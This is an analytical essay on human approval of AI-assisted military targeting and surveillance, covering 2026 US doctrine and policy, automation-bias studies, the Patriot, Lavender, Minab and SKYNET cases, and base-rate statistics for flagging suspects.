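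Armed forces also create some of the speed they cite as a reason to delegate. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that AI will shorten the time from sensor to shooter and "increase the tempo of operations", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In Small Wars Journal, the researcher Gerald Mako warns that if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, the other will feel compelled to automate its defences. He fears a battlefield version of a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse in which trading programs react to one another's sales. No such battle has happened, so he is arguing by analogy. But he does identify a real drawback, because automation that saves minutes in a crisis also leaves less time in which somebody might discover that an alarm was false.

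**Rivalry** is the hardest of the three to test, because it depends on whether adversaries will hand decisions to machines and whether doing so will help them win. Russia's V2U is some evidence that they will, but there is much less evidence that this helps. According to Glavcom, Anthony King of the University of Exeter thinks human control is the more ethical approach and, at this stage of the war, still the more effective one. There seems to be no public comparison of locked-on drones with drones that choose their own targets, so neither King nor his opponents can point to a measured difference.

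A rival could also benefit if the United States dropped human approval. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Ruben Gallego raised the danger that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces (Gallego, 2026). The host might then restrict the use of its bases or airspace. Gallego gave no example of such a plot, and he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk.

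Even if jamming, speed and rivalry were all as serious as officials claim, they would not justify removing human approval in every case. They might justify removing it for a gun that must fire within seconds or a search beyond the reach of any radio, but not for an attack on a warehouse by an aircraft with a working radio and an hour's flight ahead of it.

The argument also lacks the premise that the weapon will choose well enough. The three reasons explain why an army might want a machine to choose, but none is evidence that it will hit the right people. Supporters could respond that tired pilots make mistakes and that, according to CSIS, recognition software is meant to spot decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Researchers could test whether a given weapon chooses better than its operators in a given setting. Accurate software could also support a person instead of replacing one.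 Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that they would like an automatic check of each target against public sources such as Google Maps, with a human reviewing anything odd.

### The British debate

On 1 June 2026 Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. One British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That is probably true of some adversaries, but it is no reason to think that Britain would fight better without the requirement.

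The British government does not seem to have announced a decision or replied publicly to the report. Meanwhile, it plans to invest more than $6.6 billion in autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its military models on battlefield data. Models trained on real combat may make fewer mistakes, which would weaken one objection to relaxing the requirement. Cole and Wilkinson want the government to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it uses these systems.

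### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the change became public only when Bloomberg reviewed the document in June. The document is unclassified, but the newest edition available to the public dates from 2018.

The chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates each action. It predicts systems in which AI initiates the action, which would move the human onto the loop, supervising and able to intervene. It also says that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require the United States to adopt "completely autonomous systems", which could leave nobody able to intervene.

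That sentence contains the word "may", and the doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon. An appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the military described how targeting might develop before it had written any.

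A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came from a multiyear process, and pointed to its expanded guidance on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may well be accurate today, but because the assurance covers only "critical" decisions, it would stay true even if officials came to regard more and more decisions as routine. Many people would already describe the choice of which vehicles to show an analyst as routine.

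### The presidential memorandum and the overdue directive

Some of the missing rules were supposed to come from a revision of Directive 3000.09, which does not define its standard of "appropriate" human judgement. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

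The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so Trump probably expects annual reviews to loosen the rules, though they could just as easily tighten them. Nuclear, medical or aviation regulators might welcome a similar schedule for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

Agencies must also make sure that their AI is controllable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents controllability and clear lines of accountability as assurances about systems in the field. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition. A weapon that nobody can stop in flight might also meet it, if its operators study the results and correct the next batch. The memorandum uses the phrase "human oversight"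 only once, to accuse competitors of neglecting it, and it never requires a person to approve a strike.

Gallego wrote his letter a week after Trump signed. He doubted that 90 days left enough time to analyse how changes might endanger American troops, and he listed the existing directive's safeguards, which require weapons to work as intended, resist tampering, stay within a limited area and let operators terminate an engagement. He asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. One was how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from the recommendations of decision-support software. The current directive mostly leaves such software out, so a serious answer would have meant widening its scope. Gallego worried that haste would weaken the reviews and tests, but he did not demand human approval of every attack.

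The Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through its review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews have stopped dangerous weapons or merely delayed useful ones, which makes it hard to judge how much weakening the directive would change.

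There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon had issued the revised directive by 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 edition is probably still in force. The lack of a report doesn't prove this, because the Pentagon kept quiet about its targeting doctrine for about two months. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved its own rules on autonomous weapons.

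### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the directive was overdue, Hegseth announced to troops at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026 that a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer would build and provide autonomous weapons and other robotic systems for all the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that he took from Ukraine the lesson that no single type of drone wins wars and that the military needs a system built to adapt as fast as possible.

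The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can establish it alone if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that requires the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command to reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

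None of these announcements changes who approves a strike. The command could still make delegation easier by supplying the armed forces with weapons that can do more than their users currently allow. The Army has already ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires", a term for weapons such as artillery and missiles, by the 2028 financial year. "Autonomous" may only mean that the launcher drives itself. But Mako points out that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after the military buys it, while the rules for buying and reviewing weapons assume hardware that stays much the same for years. He expects commanders under pressure to take humans out of the loop as a practical necessity, before anyone higher up formally approves it.

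The case for giving a machine more authority as it proves reliable depends on someone tracking its reliability. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

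Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. Even so, a unit that doesn't record when its operators overruled a system, and whether they were right, will have no good way to tell whether it still needs the operators.

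## When human approval is only a formality

An army can require a person to approve every strike and still leave the decision to software. The approval is a formality if that person lacks the time, information or authority to judge each strike. An officer who accepts a thousand recommendations without reading them still formally counts as a human in the loop.

### What real approval needs

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's September hearing in the US House of Representatives, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), opened with the story of a soldier who made a real decision about whether to fire. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) retells it. In 2004, Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw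 panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, shooting to celebrate the wedding.

Ellison probably had only seconds, but that was enough because he could see the man's face for himself. Someone who approves a target needs time to examine it and evidence from outside the system that recommended it. She also needs the competence to interpret that evidence and the authority to refuse without first proving the system wrong.

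Meaningful approval requires time, independent information and the power to stop the strike, and more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. An officer with an hour to spare but only the software's own summary to read can't check whether the summary is right. Approval is also only a formality when an analyst finds the mistake but can't stop the strike.

A competent officer also knows how the software fails. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that statistical AI fails differently from traditional software, and that a small change in the input can produce a very different output. An officer who has seen a system label a truck correctly at noon may wrongly expect it to do so at dusk. Chapa wants specialised training for people who work in targeting and intelligence.

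Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who has all four may not use them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, like an analyst who accepts the label "launcher" on a builder's truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, like an analyst who never looks at the shape under the tarpaulin because the software drew no box around it.

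Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, applied the idea to time-critical decision support in a 2004 paper. She described people who disregard contradictory information, or don't look for any, once a computer has produced a solution. Time pressure makes this worse, because looking for contrary evidence can take much longer than accepting the solution.

More accurate software can also make people rely on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from over-relying on automation when it was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an officer reviews 50 a day, she will go about 20 working days between mistakes. Careful checking would seem like wasted effort on nearly all of those days.

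### What the experiments found

The most alarming numbers come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which 135 people played a simulated drone campaign of 12 rounds. The researchers first reminded them that errors could kill children. In each round, eight pictures of possible destinations appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemy or ally. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the player had to say whether it had been enemy or ally. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the player could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

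The robot agreed with players half the time and disagreed half the time, at random, though the players didn't know that. When it disagreed, players reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy after a disagreement was 53.8 per cent, barely better than chance. A second experiment used virtual robots that looked more or less human, and players again changed their minds in most cases.

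The players still used some judgement. If they had switched 58.3 per cent of the time regardless of whether they were right, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent. They kept correct answers more often than wrong ones, and those who switched had been less confident to begin with.

The players also couldn't check the picture again and never learned who had been right, so someone who guessed that the robot was 80 per cent accurate had a good reason to defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to model real military procedures. Their result is best read as a measure of how readily people defer to an adviser of unknown quality when they can't verify anything.

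In another series of experiments, people could check the answer. In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with either seven or ten seconds for each. Once they had answered, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the advice was correct.

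Automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little about AI. Those who knew the least tended to distrust it slightly, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer trust AI more, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Among trials in which it was wrong, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores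 and attitudes to AI.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, and about 44 per cent of those came with AI advice, or roughly 519 trials. The published count of 516 therefore seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the cadet already had the right answer and no reason to change it.

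The cadet result is encouraging and is the best evidence so far that automation bias in soldiers isn't inevitable, but it doesn't settle what would happen in a targeting cell. Fewer than half of the cadets who received the invitation took part, they had volunteered for a 12-minute survey, and no one would die if they were wrong. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The design could not detect errors of omission.

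Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap between 58 per cent in the drone game and 8 or 18 per cent with the aircraft. Players of the drone game could check the robot only against their memory, whereas the aircraft stayed on the screen next to a guide to its features. Independent information may protect people better than being told to stay alert. But the two studies differ in other ways, such as the talking robot, so this comparison is only suggestive.

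Some soldiers are sceptical of machine advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and none mentioned following the robot blindly. However, people rarely say they follow anything blindly, and a choice between moral principles gives them more grounds to object than a machine's label for a truck does.

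### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automation bias in the military has killed people even with software far simpler than today's. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects on its radar, classifies them by written rules and recommends which to shoot. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the jet, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

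Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a jet descending towards an airfield could meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew knew less about the surrounding air traffic than other units did.

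The crew had about a minute. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties.

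The soldiers who killed the Tornado crew had the authority to refuse and a minute to decide, which is probably longer than Ellison had in Kirkuk. But they had no second source that could show them the radar's label was wrong. It would be unfair to say they should have waited, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit them if they had, and they had no good way to estimate whether the label was more likely to be right or wrong.

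### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known allegations that human approval was only a formality concern Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. The Israeli army used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the army until early 2023, said that the system produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, up from about 50 per year previously, and that the army attacked half of the system's targets. In November 2023 the army said that the division using the Gospel had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza.

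A review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel had been trained on data about what counted as a target but not about what didn't, because the army had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. The system therefore couldn't learn from the analysts' rejections. The institute's vice president hoped that the army had since fixed this.

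A second system, Lavender, recommended people as targets. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers and shared it with the Guardian. According to the officers, Lavender had at one point listed up to 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army checked a sample, found the list 90 per cent accurate and approved its use for recommending targets.

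One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He told the reporters that as a human he contributed nothing except a "stamp of approval". The magazine reported that the main check in those 20 seconds was whether the target was a man. An officer making that check might notice if a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but would not notice if he had passed it to his brother.

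If the 90 per cent rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong on it, and the reviewers had to find those errors. This isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and outsiders don't know how the checkers decided who was a militant. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour a name, 100 officers would have needed about 23 shifts. A longer review was possible, but it would have taken a lot of staff and slowed the bombing.

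The army denies most of this. It said some of the claims were baseless and others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and international law. It says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The denial and the testimony don't fully contradict each other, since a directive can require an independent examination that a hurried officer performs in 20 seconds. Outsiders also dispute the review times. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. The public has no logs to check against either the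 six anonymous officers' accounts or the army's.

Kahn and colleagues' explanation would shift much of the blame from tired reviewers to their commanders. The six officers also said that the army had accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. If so, an officer could have spent an hour checking a name, confirmed that the man was a fighter and still approved a strike that killed his neighbours. Steve Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the general point at the September hearing that when commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within a limit that people set.

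### A thousand targets in a day

The US campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. The military claimed a pace of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that pace, a single review team working around the clock would have 1.44 minutes to review each target, and ten teams dividing the work would have 14.4 minutes per target.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong. If the human reviewers catch half of the errors, they approve 50 wrong targets, and if they catch a tenth, they approve 90. The law and the organisation chart would look the same in both cases, with a human approving every strike.

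| Wrong nominations in 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong targets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Half | 50 |
| 100 | A tenth | 90 |
| 50 | Half | 25 |
| 50 | A tenth | 45 |

The last row shows how automation bias can cancel most of the benefit of better software. Engineers have halved the software's error rate, but the reviewers have relaxed because they see fewer mistakes, so 45 wrong targets pass instead of 50. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for any campaign.

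The calculation also assumes that all review happens on the day of the strikes. Planners usually work on the opening targets of a war for weeks or months, so many of the 1,000 may have had hours of attention. In Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, officials said that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time to finalise the list, but they did not say how much time was left.

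Using ten teams instead of one gives an officer 14.4 minutes per target rather than 1.44, but this improves the review only if she uses the extra time to consult new sources. In 1.44 minutes, she can check that the coordinates match the file. The additional 13 minutes let her open a recent satellite image and search for the building's name, which could have been enough to save a school in southern Iran.

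### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and a neighbouring pharmacy. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* gives 168 dead. ProPublica reports that President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March without offering evidence. The next day, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

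The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its compound. A wall separating them went up between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show separate entrances from about the same time and a play area from 2017. The school also had its own website.

By 11 March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that the military's preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

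At first many people blamed AI for the strike on a school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, called that speculation wrong. In Bloomberg's September investigation, sources in the Pentagon inquiry blamed faulty intelligence, dated imagery and cuts to civilian-protection staff. But they also said that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, expecting the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

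If that is right, Minab involved an error of omission, in which the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that a database entry was sound. The entry was an old one, made by a person, that listed the school as a naval base. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data its customers put into the system or for spotting gaps in their intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the failure. Both accounts could be true, because software can work as specified while its users believe it does a check that nobody built into it.

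| Claim about Minab | How well supported it is | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Well supported, though Washington has not formally accepted blame | Video, missile fragments, officials' accounts of the inquiry |
| The targeting data was out of date | Well supported | Satellite images and several outlets' sources |
| US forces used Maven in the campaign | Established | Public statements by the Pentagon's AI chief |
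| A language model suggested about 1,000 targets on day one | Reported | Press accounts |
| Staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence | Reported | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg |
| AI chose the school as a target | Unsupported | No public evidence |

Maven's role in the wider campaign is fairly clear. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that Maven had merged the sensor data, matched targets to units and generated courses of action. The claim about the language model is weaker. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No source shows that these were the same targets that were struck, although the numbers are close.

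The Pentagon has been slow to clarify this. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the site of the school had been struck. In October, sources said the inquiry had been almost complete for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way.

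A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Amnesty argues more narrowly that US forces failed to take all feasible precautions, and that they could and should have known the building was a school. Neither argument depends on what the software did, because the people who attack a target have the duty to verify it.

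### Would people do better alone?

Defenders of targeting software reply that people make the same mistakes without it. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Officials working without AI had put the wrong building on a target list and kept it there, using old maps and databases that did not show the embassy at its new address. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, by the blogger dolos, calls the parallels with Minab uncanny.

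People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. A rule that always favoured the human would not have prevented this.

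Software might have caught the error at Minab. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, and a new wall with a playground behind it is a visible change. According to Bloomberg's source, after the strike became public, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag what human reviewers had missed. But Mysyshyn pointed out that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI won't correct that assumption.

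The reply is right that human error is the proper baseline, but it does not show that people do better with software than without it, and the little available data is mixed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old for a technology that changes this quickly. They also compare the machine alone with the human alone, whereas armed forces use them together. In Holbrook and colleagues' game, the two together did worse than the person alone.

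A fair test would use old target files for which investigators have since confirmed what was at each site. Most would be valid targets, with only a few schools, farms and empty buildings, because reviewers behave differently when errors are rare. One group of trained officers would judge the files with ordinary intelligence tools. A second would see the software's recommendation before judging, and a third would record a judgement before seeing it. All three groups would have the same time for each file, 90 seconds in one round and 15 minutes in another.

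They would have to count both the wrong targets each group approved and the valid ones it refused. A group that refused every target would never hit a school, but no army would adopt its methods. They would also need to record how many files each group finished in a day, because automation can increase the number of strikes, as Semafor notes.

Such a trial would not reproduce the fear and fatigue of a real campaign, so its results would need to be checked against real strikes. Feldstein asked at the hearing to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He wants post-operation reviews to establish whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets and whether their errors contributed to civilian deaths.

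The Pentagon has been losing the means to do this. Its inspector general found in May 2026 that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, that staff had left or moved to other work, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties does not have to mention whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the hearing that it should.

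## Automated judgement in surveillance

When surveillance software wrongly marks somebody as a suspect, the person may never find out, and outsiders usually have nothing to examine. The strike on Minab, by contrast, left missile fragments, a ruined school and a video, which allowed investigators to reconstruct it. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons does not address this problem, because Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and software that is not part of a weapon.

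### Autonomous decisions without a weapon

A surveillance system makes an autonomous decision when it tracks, profiles or reports a particular person and no human has approved that step for that person. Suppose an intelligence service monitors a city where a phone repairman tests his customers' SIM cards in his own handset, so the handset appears on the network with 30 different numbers in a month.

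A shop owner swaps the SIM cards in his phone. People hiding from surveillance do this too, so the service's software starts tracking his handset. It links the handset's movements to an address, a bank account and the numbers of everyone he has called, one of whom is already a suspect. It gives him a score of 87 out of 100, which is high enough to open an alert, and turns a street camera towards his shop. All this happens before anyone at the service has heard of him. The software has still stayed within its programming if its designers wanted it to look for people who swap SIM cards.

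Some surveillance judgements are already automated. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, developed a system called "noisy message" that collects Palestinians' text messages and rates how dangerous each one is, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Internal Israeli army documents that the newspaper Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe software on Hermes drones that determines whether to alert commanders to a detection. If one drone loses sight of a target, the software passes the tracking to another.

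### Where a human can stand

A weapon has one obvious place for human approval, just before it attacks. Surveillance has at least three.

| Point of approval | What the human decides | What has already happened if the human refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Whether to gather this person's data | Nothing |
| Before a search | Whether to look through stored data about him | The service holds his calls and movements |
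| Before action | Whether to question, detain or attack him | The service has also profiled him, and may have shared the profile |

Requiring human approval before collection protects people best, but it is incompatible with bulk collection because nobody can review millions of people one by one. An agency that has an officer approve every arrest can truthfully claim to keep a human in the loop, even if its software has recorded and scored a whole population.

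Later review may not undo the harm. An analyst who looks into the phone repairer's file after a month could work out what he does for a living and delete the score. But if the service has already sent the alert to the border police and an allied government, the correction has to reach both. If the police have held him for two days, his neighbours may go on suspecting him. He can't ask for a review himself, because he doesn't know about the file. And if the score helped put him on a list for an air strike, a review after the strike can only establish that he was targeted by mistake.

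### Why most flags can be wrong

The most common statistical objection to this kind of software concerns the base rate, the share of real suspects in the population. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 1,000,000 people are real suspects, and a system finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real suspects | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
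| Everyone else | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 people flagged are suspects, or about 8 per cent. As in the earlier rocket launcher example, harmless cases vastly outnumber the ones being sought, so even a small error rate makes most flags wrong.

The system's makers could still advertise it as 99 per cent accurate because it classifies about 990,000 of the million people correctly, although a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.9 per cent accurate by the same measure.

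For half of the flags to be right, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. A second check with the same error rates could do even better if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would leave 810 suspects and about 100 other people, so 89 per cent of the remaining names would be right, though the two checks together would miss 190 suspects. A second program that examined the same phone records would probably repeat the first one's mistake and flag the repairer again, whereas an officer who walked past his shop would not.

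An 8 per cent hit rate is about 80 times better than picking people at random, which could help an analyst choose which files to read first. But it would be a terrible basis for arrests, because the police would detain about 11 innocent people for every suspect. Whether such a system is good enough therefore depends on what happens to the people it flags.

The objection is older than the current generation of AI. In written answers after a US Senate hearing on data mining, Harper (2007) cited a paper he had co-written, which argued that predictive data mining is unlikely, for statistical reasons, to find terrorists. He put the burden of proof on supporters of the technique. At the time, nobody outside the agencies could check, because the programmes were secret.

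### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, tested a programme called SKYNET that searched Pakistani mobile phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. *SKYNET* (2012), a leaked set of top-secret NSA slides that The Intercept published in 2015, describes the method.

The NSA started with the phones of seven known couriers and looked for others that "behave similarly". It searched about 55 million selectors (identifiers such as phone numbers) that it had seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. For each selector, it computed 80 features of how the phone's user travelled and made calls.

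Its analysts first compared each phone with the couriers' average behaviour, which worked badly. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. For each of the seven couriers, they trained the model on the other six and on 100,000 random selectors that they assumed were innocent, then checked whether it could pick out the one they had left out. To get more examples, they also took phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

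| Training data | False alarms when the model misses half the couriers | False alarms among 55 million selectors | Selectors in the top 500 that the NSA was already targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Seven couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the figure of 99,000. That figure applies to the weaker model, but the low base rate is a problem even for the better one. If Pakistan had 100 such couriers (an invented number), the better model would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 other people, so about 1 per cent of the people it flagged would be couriers. Its false alarm rate is 125 times lower than in the city example, but couriers are much rarer than suspects were there.

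Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected mainly to the data. He said in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. He also told Ars Technica that the results would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing. The NSA avoided that mistake at least with the seven couriers, since it left each one out of the training data in turn.

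Ball's complaint about the size of the sample is harder to answer. A model that misses half of seven couriers has found three or four, so finding one more or one fewer would change the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The extra phone numbers are also a problem, because the NSA selected them partly for their owners' interesting travel patterns and then used them to teach the model how couriers travel.

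The NSA also took agreement with its own earlier choices as a good sign. The model's top 500 included 21 selectors that were already targeted, while random picking would have produced fewer than one. This shows that the model's choices resemble those the analysts had made before, but not that either set was right. The slides present the rest as a discovery of "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns".

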